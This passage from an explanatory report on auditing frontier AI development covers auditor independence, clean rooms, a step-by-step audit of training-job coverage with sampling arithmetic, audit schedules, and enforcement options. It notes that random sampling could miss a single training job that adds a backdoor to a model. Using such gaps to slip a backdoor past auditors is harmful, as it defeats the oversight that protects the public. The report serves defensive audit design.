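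In-house auditors expose fewer secrets but may be less independent. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a hybrid, where an internal head of audit works with outside specialists and gives them different levels of access. Their other options for protecting sensitive information include clean rooms (controlled places for examining it) and limits on how long or how quickly auditors can access it.

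Suppose that the company reaches its target and claims that at least 95% of last month's 1,000 jobs met policy. An outside auditor could check the claim as follows:

1. The company gives the auditor its counting rules, its policy and a single digest of the complete job list. It can't change the list afterwards without changing the digest.
2. The auditor compares the list with records from outside the training team, such as the cloud provider's bill and the GPUs' activity records, to look for missing jobs.
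3. The auditor chooses jobs at random and verifies their attestations in a clean room, using a verification program that the auditor controls. Only the totals leave the room.
4. The auditor signs a public statement that identifies the period, the scope, the standard and the conclusion. The underlying figures and job records remain private.

A test that samples 59 jobs and allows no failures would pass a company with true coverage below 95% less than 5% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. But it would pass a company with 98% coverage only about 30% of the time. A larger test that samples 311 jobs and allows up to nine failures would pass that company at least nine times in ten, while keeping the risk of passing a company below 95% at about 5%.

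Random sampling can verify a percentage but may easily miss a single job that added a backdoor, so the auditor should check all 90 post-training jobs and every step behind the released models.

Gomez and colleagues consider audit schedules ranging from annual to continuous. They report that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could come after three releases. A developer could run automated checks continuously and have an outside auditor examine each major release before it reaches customers.

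An audit also needs consequences. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power and health care. One option it proposes for AI is an industry body that certifies developers after a third-party audit and lists them in a public register. The register would show which developers had passed, but not their coverage. The standards might also be lenient, because membership would be voluntary. The strictest option is a government regulator with inspections, its own penetration tests and quarterly risk reports. This would cost developers the most. The regulator could fine them or suspend their operations, whereas the industry body could do little more than withdraw a certificate and publicise the failure.
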